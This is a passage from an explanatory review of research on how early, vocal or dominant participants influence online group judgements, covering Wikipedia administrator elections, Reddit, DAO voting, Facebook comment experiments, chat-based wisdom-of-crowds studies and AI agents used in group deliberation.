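Chen and colleagues gave each voter in the 3,339 elections with at least ten votes a position from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. Divergence rose by 0.33 from first to last. After they adjusted for each voter's usual way of writing and for differences between elections, the rise was 0.45, so it is not simply due to terse people voting late. Even among support votes in elections that ended with more than 90% support, divergence rose by 0.31.

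From the first voter to the last, deferential language increased by only 0.12 standard deviations, while grounding fell by 0.08 and specificity by 0.06. Average changes this small don't show that most late voters defer. If most voters do defer, Chen and colleagues warn, eighty support votes may rest on a handful of independent assessments.

The rise was steeper among editors on the edge of the community. Chen and colleagues linked editors in a network if they had voted in the same election, and found that well-connected editors kept adding substance for longer, as did people who had voted in many previous elections. Occasional voters may have less to gain from examining a candidate closely, or may not know where to look.

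Friendship could also explain part of the pattern. In failed elections, support tended to start high and then fall, and Leskovec and colleagues suspect this is because candidates' friends vote first. Friends can easily name something the candidate has done well. Adjusting for each voter's usual style doesn't remove this effect, because the same person may know one candidate and not the next.

### Whether late voters copy the tally

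Late voters might skip the checking because the tally already looks decisive, which would resemble an information cascade. Or they might see little point in repeating relevant evidence that earlier voters have already posted. Chen and colleagues call this second possibility *information saturation* and think it explains their results better.

Reasons became thinner faster in contested elections, where divergence rose by 0.45, than in landslides, where it rose by 0.25. The reverse would be expected if a decisive tally discouraged people from adding evidence. Evidence from earlier voters also predicted thinner reasons later on, but their deferential language did not, so late voters don't seem to have been imitating a habit of writing "per above".

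The researchers then measured the total amount of text that earlier voters had written. When they held this amount fixed, the effect of a voter's position fell from 0.33 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The amount of earlier text still predicted divergence.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because the amount of earlier text grows with every vote. Chen and colleagues used the logarithm of that amount, which rises quickly at first and then slowly. If all reasons are equally long, for example, the text doubles between the second voter's arrival and the third's, but grows by only 1% between the 100th and the 101st. If reasons become thinner quickly at first and then level off, whatever the cause, the logarithm would follow that curve better than position does, and could absorb the effect of position even if nobody had read the text.

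Saturation also concerns what people wrote, not which way they voted. Leskovec and colleagues examined the votes themselves, in elections that largely overlap with those in the later study. When more than about 30% of the votes so far were in support, the next voter supported the candidate less often, on average, than that share would predict. The researchers suggest that people are keener to vote when they disagree with the trend, but the same pattern would appear if the candidate's friends voted first and everybody else was less enthusiastic.

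Individual editors also varied widely around this average. Among those who had voted in more than 400 elections, some overwhelmingly opposed candidates whose support was below 70%, while others often supported candidates whom most voters had opposed.

The first few votes strongly predicted the result, but their order mattered little. Candidates whose first vote was in favour and second against succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.2% for those who received the same votes in reverse, so a favourable first vote gave no visible advantage. This doesn't rule out copying, because in the cascade model people respond to the size of the lead, not the order of the votes that produced it.

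*WiDe-analysis* (2024) describes research in which early votes also predicted the outcome of editors' debates over whether to delete an article. As on Stack Exchange, this alone is not evidence that early votes influence the outcome.

### Sensible and empty deference

Chen and colleagues measure only the scrutiny that voters put on the record, so they can't distinguish a voter who read a candidate's last 500 edits before writing "per above" from one who wrote the same words after reading nothing. They also can't separate a sensible decision not to repeat evidence from herding on that evidence.

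A set of 1,387 comments has been published for people to classify, but nobody has classified them yet. Human readers could check whether the word lists work and distinguish votes that point to a specific earlier argument from those that merely agree. They still couldn't tell how much a voter had checked before writing a two-word comment.

### How the new administrators performed

If thin votes led to bad choices, administrators elected with many of them should have done worse later. Chen and colleagues tested this for 1,902 successful candidates, using Wikipedia's public logs. They measured performance by combining how much each administrator did, how many kinds of action they took, how long they served, whether they stayed active and whether Wikipedia removed them for misconduct.

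The researchers found no sign of harm. An increase of one standard deviation in an election's average divergence was associated with a change of only −0.011 in the combined measure (p = 0.51), and divergence had no clear link with removal for misconduct. Administrators from elections with higher divergence served 173 days longer, which the researchers think may reflect the candidates' popularity.

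The null result is less reassuring about administrators' judgement than about their activity, because an administrator who made poor decisions every day would rate well unless Wikipedia removed them. The logs also can't show whether editors rejected good candidates, or whom they would have chosen if they had voted independently.

The researchers also used the 75% threshold to test whether candidates who only just passed did worse than expected. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant, but they ranged from −0.38 to −0.23 on the combined measure, so narrow winners may have performed somewhat worse. The study found no evidence that deferential votes caused this.

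On this evidence, a candidate who wins by a large margin may have received less scrutiny than the margin suggests, even when the choice is sound. This could matter later if, for example, editors trust an administrator in a dispute because the vote was nearly unanimous.

Bureaucrats could correct for this, since the rules give detailed reasons more weight when the outcome is unclear. Chen and colleagues found no sign that bureaucrats did so in 336 elections that ended with between 65% and 80% support, but the test could reliably detect only effects of about ten percentage points or more. Only 10% of candidates with 65% to 75% support passed, which left little room for the pass rate to fall further.

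### Showing evidence separately from endorsements

If saturation is the cause, hiding the tally would not be enough, because the discussion would still fill up with evidence. Chen and colleagues propose that each voter mark whether they are adding new evidence or endorsing a reason already given. The site would then list the distinct claims, collapse repeated endorsements, and show both the percentage in favour and the number of voters who added evidence. A result might read "95% support from 84 voters, 12 of whom added evidence".

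In a stronger version, people would write their reasons before seeing anyone else's. The site would show where they agreed and disagreed only after everyone had finished.

Neither proposal has been tried. The first proposal could undercount useful work. If ten people separately check the same edits and agree that the candidate handled them well, their agreement is valuable, but only the first person has added new evidence. Voters might also invent minor points to count as contributors. Asking for reasons in advance avoids the undercounting because it preserves repeated findings, but it requires more effort from every voter.

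Chen and colleagues expect AI-written summaries at the top of discussions to make late voters' reasons even less substantial, by giving people a ready-made conclusion to endorse. They can't test this because their data end in 2013.

Since October 2024, Wikipedia has also appointed some administrators by secret ballot. In these administrator elections, editors discuss the candidates for five days and then vote over seven days, and nobody sees the totals until the end. Their main purpose was to make the process less unpleasant for candidates. Voters can't copy a running tally, but they also don't have to give reasons, so there is even less evidence of how carefully each person decided.

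### When Reddit users reward dissent

Members of the Reddit community r/AmItheAsshole judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts that other users describe. They post their judgements as comments, usually with reasons, and vote on one another's comments. After 18 hours, the highest-scoring comment decides the official verdict. In *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, Mellody used 6.8 million comments from 2022 to test whether readers prefer comments that agree with the majority so far.

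| Consensus when the comment appeared | Average score of dissenting comments, compared with agreeing ones |
|---|---|
| Very weak | 9% lower |
| Weak | 21% higher |
| Average | 30% higher |
| Strong | 13% higher |
| Very strong | 22% lower |

Mellody suggests that groups first want a provisional answer, then want to test it against other views, and finally want to settle the matter. These preferences would counter simple herding for much of a discussion, since readers often rewarded people who disagreed with the majority.

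But the measure of consensus multiplies the majority's share by the logarithm of the number of earlier comments, and it correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of comments alone. A "very strong" consensus therefore mostly means a long thread. Using only the majority's share, Mellody found that readers favoured dissent when the majority was narrow and agreement when it was wide, with no early preference for agreement. As in the Wikipedia elections, the effect of the opinions already expressed is hard to separate from the effect of the number of people who expressed them.

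Only 3.7% of the comments disagreed with the majority at the time. People may dissent mainly when they have a good argument, which would raise the average score of dissenting comments even if readers did not favor dissent itself. Mellody also left out comments with scores below 1, because the community's rules reserve downvotes for irrelevant comments. If readers downvoted dissenters anyway, leaving out those comments made dissent look more popular than it was.

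### When the author of a proposal votes first

The people who write a proposal may influence a vote more than ordinary early voters do. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied this in online organisations where members' voting power is usually proportional to the digital tokens they hold. Their data cover 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, a voting platform that by default shows the running tally and everyone's votes.

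Options that the proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. The advantage was 27.1 points for options that approved the proposal and 7.7 points for the option listed first instead of second. Balietti and colleagues call these statistical associations "biases" but don't claim that each feature changed people's votes.

Authors' own tokens explain part of their advantage. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's tokens reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so about two-thirds of it came from other voters. In proposals with at least ten voters, 54% of authors cast the first vote and 83.5% voted before half of the other participants had, so most were not joining the winning side late.

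People following the author could explain the remaining 29.7 points, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Most authors presumably vote for their own proposals, and many organisations discuss and revise proposals before holding a formal vote. If only popular proposals reach a formal vote, the author and the majority will usually agree even if nobody looks at the author's vote.

Some of the pattern fits deference. The author's advantage was 58.8 points overall but 27 to 33 points in the largest financial organisations, where members have more reason to study a proposal. With the author's tokens removed, the advantage was 42.4 points when the author's choice came first on the ballot and 17.7 points when it didn't. But authors write and order the options, so they may put one first because they already expect it to win.

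## Facebook comments: what a few visible commenters do to everyone else

People can respond to the words of a comment, whatever its score. Many people worry that a vocal minority uses comments to shape what everyone else thinks. This worry assumes that few people write comments, that they differ from those who only read, and that their comments change readers' opinions. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, if the few commenters were typical of all readers, their comments would be a fair sample of opinion.

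### Who writes the comments

There is strong evidence that a few people write most comments. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) examined 260 million comments that 6.2 million people posted between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, while the least active 50% wrote 15%. Commenters in the top 1% wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter. Comments were most concentrated among a few people on political news and popular stories, and this concentration increased before presidential elections. These figures exclude people who read without commenting, so the share of readers who write most of the comments is even smaller.

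A few people also receive a large share of the replies. The University of Georgia's *Network interactions* describes Itai Himelboim's research on more than 200,000 people in 35 political and philosophical newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. About 2% of the people who started threads attracted about half of the replies, and the imbalance was greater in larger groups. In a sample of these popular posters' messages, only 12% contained their own comments or opinions, and most passed on material from news sources. In a related experiment with nearly 200 people in simulated forums, good posts that had few replies attracted few more.

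Commenters often differ from other readers too. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, cite figures from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, where women made up 45% of online readers but only 20% of active commenters. Kim and Noh used a language model to classify a sample of Naver comments. It labelled 15.2% of comments from the most active 1% of commenters as hateful, compared with 5.8% from the least active 40%. These figures don't compare commenters with silent readers.

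Donati and Song compared comments with one-click reactions to the same posts in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026). In early 2025, they paid to show Facebook posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Americans. In strongly Republican areas, the posts received about 7.5 reactions per 100 viewers, of which 7 were supportive, such as "like" or "love", but only 1.3 comments per 100 viewers, of which 0.3 were supportive. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the posts were much less popular than the reactions suggested. But most viewers neither reacted nor commented, and Facebook chose viewers it expected to engage, so neither measure shows what people in those areas thought overall.

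### Two comments under the same post

Donati and Song then tested how comments affect new readers. Working with Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, they advertised a post about pollution in Black communities to about one million other Facebook users between 26 March and 13 April 2025. A testing tool from Meta, Facebook's owner, randomly assigned people in each of 18 groups of postal areas to one of four versions of the post. The versions had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each.

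The comments came from real users in the earlier campaign. One supportive comment read "Environmental racism", and one opposing comment read "Typical Progressive racism claptrap." The researchers hid all other comments, including new ones as they arrived, so that earlier and later viewers saw the same comments. They also kept the number of shares equal and the number of reactions similar.

Viewers could see how many comments a post had, but had to open it to read them. The table shows how many viewers per 100,000 took each action without comments, and how much each kind of comment section changed that number.

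| Action | No comments | Two supportive | One of each | Two opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engagement | 485 | +47 | +62 | +87 |
| Opening the post | 254 | +49 | +49 | +48 |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 20 | −3 | +2 | +9 |
| Clicking the link | 228 | +3 | +12 | +34 |

All three comment sections led about 19% more people to open the post. Opposing comments also raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive comments had no clear effect on either measure.

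The 43% increase is based on small numbers. Without comments, the post received roughly 50 reactions, comments and shares from more than 260,000 people. With opposing comments, it received roughly 75 from a group of similar size. A stricter test, which accounts for the experiment having only 72 separate advertisements, gives p = 0.077 for this increase and p = 0.019 for the increase in link clicks. The evidence that opposing comments had more effect than supportive ones is stronger, with p = 0.014 for reactions, comments and shares.

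Most of the extra reactions, comments and shares supported the post. Hostile comments may therefore have provoked its supporters to respond, much as undeserved downvotes provoked upvotes on the news site. But the effect was largest in Republican areas and uncertain in Democratic ones, where supporters were probably more common.

The results also imply that the opposing comments had a large effect on the few people who read them. Only about 300 in every 100,000 viewers opened the post, but opposing comments produced 31 more link clicks per 100,000 viewers than supportive ones. If the extra clicks came only from people who had opened the post, about one in ten of those people clicked because the comments were opposing rather than supportive. That is a large effect for two short comments, so it matters whether the four versions reached similar people.

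### Whether the four versions reached similar people

Random assignment determined who could see each version, but Facebook's algorithm chose which of those people saw it. If older people responded more to one version, the algorithm might show it to them more often. Differences in the results would then partly reflect differences between the audiences, a problem known as *divergent delivery*.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 181,890 tests. They compared the audiences for different versions on characteristics such as age and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for advertising. They found a significant difference in 25% of these comparisons, when about 5% would be expected if the audiences were alike.

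Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, found no sign that the versions reached different audiences when their settings were identical and left the algorithm little choice. But only three of the tests met their strictest conditions. They also found no imbalance in 17 further tests or in one they set up themselves, but they don't claim that any settings guarantee similar audiences.

Donati and Song followed this advice. They gave all versions equal budgets, launched them together, and asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to respond. They also tried to limit each person to one viewing, and spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen areas, because an algorithm can't be selective if everyone sees the advertisement. The audiences for the four versions were similar in age and gender, and cost a similar amount to reach. People opened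 the post equally often whichever comments it had, as expected if the audiences were alike.

Some doubt remains despite these precautions. People saw the post 1.12 times on average. Meta's figures for audience size are approximate, so estimates of the share of the audience reached range from 95% to an impossible 117%. Donati and Song also couldn't compare the audiences on all the data available to the algorithm, such as how often people had clicked on earlier advertisements. One version might have reached more people who click often, though such people would probably have opened the post more often too.

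### What opposing comments did to opinions and donations

A click doesn't show what someone thinks, so Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment with 3,868 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person saw three posts about racial justice. Depending on the person's group, all three posts had no comments, two supportive comments each or two opposing comments each. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes and chose how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would donate to Color of Change.

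Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 45th percentile. Without comments, 73% of people chose to donate. Opposing comments reduced that share by 5.3 percentage points (7.2% in relative terms) and the average donation by $2.60 (about 10%). Supportive comments had no clear effect on attitudes or donations.

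The experiment supports the claim that a few comments can change readers' opinions, at least immediately after reading. But the survey showed the comments to every participant, while only about 0.3% of viewers on Facebook opened the post, so the average effect on everyone who scrolls past such a post is probably much smaller. Questions about racial justice have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether readers' judgement became less accurate. But fewer than one in five comments in the original campaign gave a reason, so readers probably changed their views without learning much about the issue.

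Opposing comments could nonetheless increase the organisation's income. If they bring 15% more visitors to its website and make each visitor 7.2% less likely to donate, the number of donors rises by about 7%. Donati and Song caution that the extra visitors may be less willing to donate than the usual visitors, because more of them come from conservative areas.

### Why opposing comments may have had more effect

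Donati and Song explain their results by *salience*, or how much something stands out. In their model, the salience of a comment section is

s = φ + |x| + γ × (−log p)

Here φ is the prominence of the comment count, and x is the difference between the comments' position and the post's. They set x to 0 for supportive comments and −1 for opposing ones. The reader expected comments of that kind with probability p, and γ is the weight of surprise.

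Suppose φ and γ are both 1, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the comments will oppose the post. With natural logarithms, supportive comments have a salience of 1 + 0 + 0.36 = 1.36, and opposing comments have 1 + 1 + 1.20 = 3.20. In the model, greater salience draws more attention to the post and its comments together, which leads to more clicks. It also increases w, the share of that attention that goes to the comments. The reader's attitude then changes by w × x, so opposing comments move it away from the post.

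Hostile comments probably surprised many people. Among survey participants who saw no comments, 48% thought progressives would be more likely to comment on the post, and 17% thought conservatives would.

Other results give the model less support. Donati and Song set x to 0 for supportive comments, which means these comments can't change attitudes in the model, so the model doesn't explain why they had so little effect. The model also implies that opposing comments should hold more attention than supportive ones, but in the survey both kinds made people spend about 25 to 27 seconds longer on the posts. However, viewing time is only a rough measure of attention.

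Readers may instead have taken the comments as evidence of what other people think. Democrats who saw opposing comments estimated that progressive views were less common among participants, but Republicans' and Independents' estimates did not clearly change. Since Republicans also donated less, beliefs about other people's views can't explain the whole effect. The comments may also have persuaded some readers or made the organisation seem less credible.

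On Facebook, conservative readers may have engaged more because they agreed with the opposing comments. The posts were all progressive and the opposing comments all conservative, so the experiments can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of ideology. Showing progressive comments under a conservative post would help to distinguish them.

### How good comments affect the next ones

Donati and Song hid new comments, so they couldn't study how earlier comments affect later ones. Berry and Taylor (2017) studied this effect on large public Facebook pages in the summer of 2016, in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*. For each of 45.4 million combinations of person and post, they randomly chose whether the page would show the newest comments first or those with the most positive feedback, such as likes. People could change the order, but Böwing and Gildersleve note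 that most users of comment sections keep the default.

Professional raters scored 100,000 comments for quality from 1 to 5. Berry and Taylor counted a comment as high quality if it scored at least 3, meaning it helped to continue the conversation. They then trained a program to estimate the probability that a comment was high quality from its text. Ordering by feedback raised the average estimated probability for the comments at the top of the page from 0.20 to 0.45. Commenters who saw this order were 50% more likely to write a high-quality comment.

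Ordering comments by feedback seems to have led the same people to write better comments, rather than only attracting better writers. Berry and Taylor looked at people who had written at least ten comments in the two weeks before the experiment. Ordering by feedback improved the comments of people at every level of past quality, and hardly changed how many comments they wrote. Perhaps the comments at the top showed them what was normal.

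Many low-quality comments contained only a friend's name, which people posted to alert the friend to the post. When the newest comments appeared first, readers may have seen many of these and added their own. The improvement in average quality could therefore partly reflect fewer of these comments rather than better arguments. The measure also didn't cover accuracy or the range of opinions in a discussion.

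Only a small share of each post's viewers were in the experiment, so it shows how individuals respond to good comments but not how a thread would develop if everyone saw the same order. Position may give early comments a lasting advantage. In threads with more than 1,000 comments, the quality of the top comments stopped rising when the page used feedback to order them. Berry and Taylor suggest that some comments had collected so many likes that good new ones couldn't overtake them.

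### How the first reply sets the subject

Early replies can also narrow what later ones discuss, even when everyone is trying to help. In *When Online Discussions Are Social, Do They Become Less Informative?*, Hamilton, Schlosser and Chen describe a family who asked on the travel site TripAdvisor for a clean, affordable hotel in Seattle. The first reply discussed the location of one hotel and ignored cleanliness, and the next three did the same.

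In *Who's driving this conversation?*, Hamilton, Schlosser and Chen (2017) studied three forums about hotels and restaurants. The second person to reply was more likely to mention a feature, such as location, if the first had mentioned it, even after the researchers allowed for what the original question had mentioned. The third person tended to repeat features from both earlier replies. This overlap could mean that most people care about the same things, but in four experiments, people repeated features from earlier replies even when those features clearly didn't matter to the person asking.

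Participants repeated other people's points more when the researchers gave them the goal of connecting with others than when they gave them the goal of providing accurate information. They sometimes repeated points that favoured a worse choice by the asker's own criteria. Unlike attitudes to racial justice, such advice can be judged against those criteria, and copying can make it worse.

Repetition can also mislead companies that use forums to learn what customers want. A hotel chain that sees four people mention location may conclude that travellers care about it more than cleanliness, when three of them were following the first. Hiding earlier replies would prevent this, but Hamilton and colleagues warn that people might then contribute less, because they like forums partly for the feeling of belonging to a group. They found that encouraging people to give accurate information also reduced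 repetition.

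## Live chat rooms: first speakers and talkative members

In a live chat, one person may speak first, another may write the most messages, and a third may move the group's answer towards their own view. The claim that strong personalities dominate parallel discussion does not separate these roles. Somebody who writes a third of the messages may be a lone dissenter whom nobody believes, while the first speaker may get their way only because most people already agreed with them. To tell whether a person moved the group, researchers need to know what everyone thought before the chat as well as what the group concluded.

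### Whether text evens out status

Early research on computer-mediated discussion was mostly about rank, not personality. In *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) explored how people take part in such discussion. Eliane Boucher and colleagues explain that text might make groups more equal because it removes cues such as dress and manner, which may weaken the influence of social status. Psychologists call this the status equalisation hypothesis.

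Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied groups of one high-status member and three low-status members. Each group made some decisions in meetings and comparable ones by e-mail, and the researchers varied whether the high-status member's expertise was relevant. In meetings, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the "first advocate", the first person to argue for a particular decision. First advocates also had more influence than later advocates. These inequalities were marked only when the high-status member's expertise was relevant.

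Participation was more equal by e-mail. To the researchers' surprise, high- and low-status members also shared the role of first advocate, which made influence more equal. E-mail may therefore have changed who went first while going first remained an advantage.

Dubrovsky and colleagues controlled status and expertise, not speaking order. First advocates in the meetings may have been influential because they had higher status or knew more. People who feel sure of an answer may also speak sooner. To measure the effect of speaking first, researchers would have to choose the first speaker at random. E-mail also usually gives people more time than live chat to read earlier messages before they reply.

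Other researchers found no equalisation. *Participation Equality and Influence* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1993) compared three-person groups that met face to face with groups that used computers. The researchers expected low-status members to participate more equally and have more influence in the computer groups, but the results did not support this. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), by the same researchers, reported three experiments in which status differences persisted in both kinds of group. They suggest that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium.

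The results may conflict because text hides only the signs of status that people would otherwise see or hear. Strangers in a chat may not know which of them is a professor, but colleagues can still tell who is senior in a company chat that shows job titles beside names.

More equal participation also does not necessarily produce better decisions. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1986), in *Experiments in Group Decision Making*, found that groups made equally good decisions face to face and by computer, but were less likely to reach agreement by computer.

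### Giving one person a larger audience

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) decided at random whose estimates others would see, so that influence would not depend on who chose to speak. They put people in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone and then had two chances to revise.

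In each of 13 groups with a decentralised network, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In each of 13 groups with a centralised network, 39 people saw only the estimate of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. In eight control groups, people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

A central person "leaned towards the truth" if their first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true value. The table shows the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

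| What people could see | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| No other estimates | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person who leaned towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person who leaned away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The central person could make a group's estimate much more or much less accurate. They leaned towards the truth in 30 of the 57 estimates that the researchers could analyse, hardly more often than expected by chance. Averaged over all 57, the groups' error fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.08 in the decentralised groups. Concentrating influence in one person therefore made the outcome less predictable but did not make these groups less accurate on average.

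A central person didn't have to be accurate to improve the group's average. If the average is 110 and the true value is 150, someone who guessed 300 is further from the truth than the group, but can still improve the average by drawing the others upwards a little.

The decentralised groups improved because people with larger errors tended to revise their estimates more, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's estimate was from those they saw. More accurate people changed their estimates less and drew other people's estimates towards their own. *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (2022) uses a mathematical model to show that, in general, social influence improves a crowd's answer if the more accurate people have more influence, and worsens it if they have less.

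It would have been hard for a group to meet that condition by appointing a leader in advance, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on the next. The average correlation was 0.04 for questions about quantities and 0.03 for those about percentages.

### A worked example with a dominant member

People in these networks exchanged only numbers, so the central person could neither argue nor talk more than anyone else. In an open chat, everyone can read everyone, but one person may still gain more influence by persuading others or by writing more. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, describe this with a simple model. If one member is more influential than the rest, the group's average after the discussion is

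C × H + (1 − C) × L

Here H is the influential member's first estimate, L is the average first estimate of the others, and C is the influential member's share of the influence. In a group of five with equal influence, C is 0.2.

Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 250, so their average is 110. The person who said 70 dominates the chat and gets a share of 0.4. The others average 120, so the group's new average is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 120 = 100. This reduces the error from 30 to 20 if the true value is 80, but increases it from 20 to 30 if the true value is 130.

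The next table shows what happens if each of the five dominates in turn.

| First estimate of the dominant member | Group's average afterwards | Error if the truth is 80 | Error if the truth is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dominates | 110 | 30 | 20 |
| 60 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 102.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 105 | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 145 | 65 | 15 |

If the truth is 80, four of the five possible dominant members improve the group's answer. If it is 130, only one does. Becker and colleagues use φ for the share of people whose first estimate is on the same side of the average as the truth, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If influence is unrelated to people's estimates, φ is roughly the chance that a discussion will help. The chance can differ from φ because an influential person with an extreme guess can pull the average past the truth. If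 the person who said 250 had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the average would move to 180, which is worse than 110 even if the truth is 130.

But φ predicts how often discussion helps, not how accurate groups become on average. If the true answer is 80, the errors in the five cases average 30, the same as if nobody dominated, because the one bad case offsets the four good ones. If the true answer is 130, the errors average 26, more than the original 20. In this model, giving extra influence to a random member can never reduce the average error.

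*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reports a more favourable result from four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. Groups with more concentrated influence had smaller errors when first estimates included a long tail of high guesses, while groups with more equal influence did better when they didn't. Random influence alone can't explain the smaller errors, so they may have depended on who gained influence. For example, people with absurdly high guesses may have persuaded few others.

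### Who moved the answer in three minutes of chat

Becker and colleagues tested the predictions about φ with 4,000 people from Mechanical Turk, in groups of 20. Each group answered one question, such as what a Picasso painting sold for at auction. In 100 groups, people gave an estimate, chatted for three minutes and gave a final estimate. In the other 100, they saw a list of each other's estimates and revised their own four times without talking. The researchers paid everyone for accuracy. They also reanalysed four published experiments, including Lorenz and colleagues' experiment with Zurich students.

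The table shows how often the group's average moved closer to the truth.

| | Most first estimates on the truth's side of the average | Most on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, earlier data | 66% | 36% |
| Chat, new experiment | 69% | 40% |
| Numbers only, earlier data | 63% | 58% |
| Numbers only, new experiment | 49% | 44% |

Whether chat helped depended heavily on where the first estimates lay. Across all the questions in the new experiment, it helped 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An experimenter who chose questions with a high φ would have concluded that discussion makes groups wiser, and one who chose questions with a low φ would have concluded the opposite. This could explain much of the disagreement in earlier research.

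The comparison between chat and exchanging numbers is less certain. Chat did better in the new experiment when most people were on the truth's side, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When most were on the other side, the two methods did about equally well (p = 0.82). The researchers argue that φ hardly affects groups that exchange only numbers, but when they treated φ as a continuous share instead of dividing groups at one half, it predicted improvement for both methods. In the earlier data, its coefficient was slightly larger for exchanging numbers than for chat (5.60 against 4.86).

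Becker and colleagues tested whether talkative people influenced the group's answer by identifying who sent the most messages in each chat. In both the earlier data and the new experiment, groups were significantly more likely to improve if that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer.

Talkative people were not noticeably more accurate. The correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was −0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment. A group that follows its most talkative member is therefore following someone about as likely to be right as anyone else.

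These results support the claim that talkative people have extra influence, but don't prove it. When most people are on the truth's side, the most talkative person usually is too, so the group might improve because of the majority, regardless of who wrote the most. Becker and colleagues compared groups by the talkative person's position without holding the majority's position constant. A more direct test is whether φ mattered more when a few people wrote most of the messages. The results pointed that way in both datasets, but were well within what chance could produce (p ≈ 0.3).

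The number of messages is also a rough measure of influence. Someone who posts one convincing calculation may persuade more people than someone who writes "I think it's higher" ten times. Counting messages doesn't identify strong personalities either. Each person in the new experiment took part in only one chat, so the researchers couldn't tell whether someone who talked a lot about paintings would also dominate a discussion of air travel.

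The 20 strangers had only three minutes to talk, and longer conversations might give quieter members a chance to catch up. But the strangers were also anonymous, and Becker and colleagues suspect that individuals may have more influence in organisations, where people know each other's rank and reputation.

### Chats in which nobody can talk more

Becker and colleagues recommend having everyone contribute equally, or embedding people in small overlapping groups so that no one becomes too influential, but they did not test either idea. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave AI agents equal turns in a simulated chat room. Three small language models from different companies each spoke once per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds. The researchers told them to write messages of about seven words, as people had in similar experiments.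 The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' first answers in all four tasks, which included counting disks in a jar and forecasting football results. On two tasks, the researchers also tried groups of three copies of the same model, and talking did not make these groups more accurate. The experiment did not measure which model swayed the others, and the rules prevented any model from talking more, so it can't show whether talkative agents dominate. Giving every model an equal voice had a drawback, because in three of the four tasks, one model's own answers were more accurate than the group's. But the best model differed between tasks, so nobody could have known in advance which one to follow.

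### An AI that argues with the majority

People can be afraid to disagree even when everyone has an equal opportunity to write. One old remedy is a devil's advocate, who argues against the option the group prefers. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that groups in earlier research performed better with this technique than when they relied on expert advice without structured disagreement. But the group may become less accepting of the person who plays the role, and may not take insincere objections seriously.

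In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the role to an AI agent. They divided 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the seniors reasons to favour stability and the junior reasons to favour an ambitious choice. They told everyone that the seniors would evaluate the junior afterwards and decide whether to award a bonus worth a third of the junior's basic pay, but in the end everyone received the same amount.

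Each group held two 20-minute chats, one about whom to promote and one about which company to hire. In one of the chats, an agent based on GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants then rated the discussion on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
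| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

Both measures of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. Juniors also reported feeling somewhat safer, but that increase could easily be due to chance. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could have missed a real improvement. Even with the AI, juniors felt much less safe than seniors.

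These ratings don't show whether juniors spoke more or changed the group's choice. A junior might be happier because the AI raised their objection for them, even if the seniors then ignored it. The tasks also required groups to weigh stability against ambition, which has no correct answer, so higher satisfaction doesn't mean the groups decided better.

### Reflecting before the chat begins

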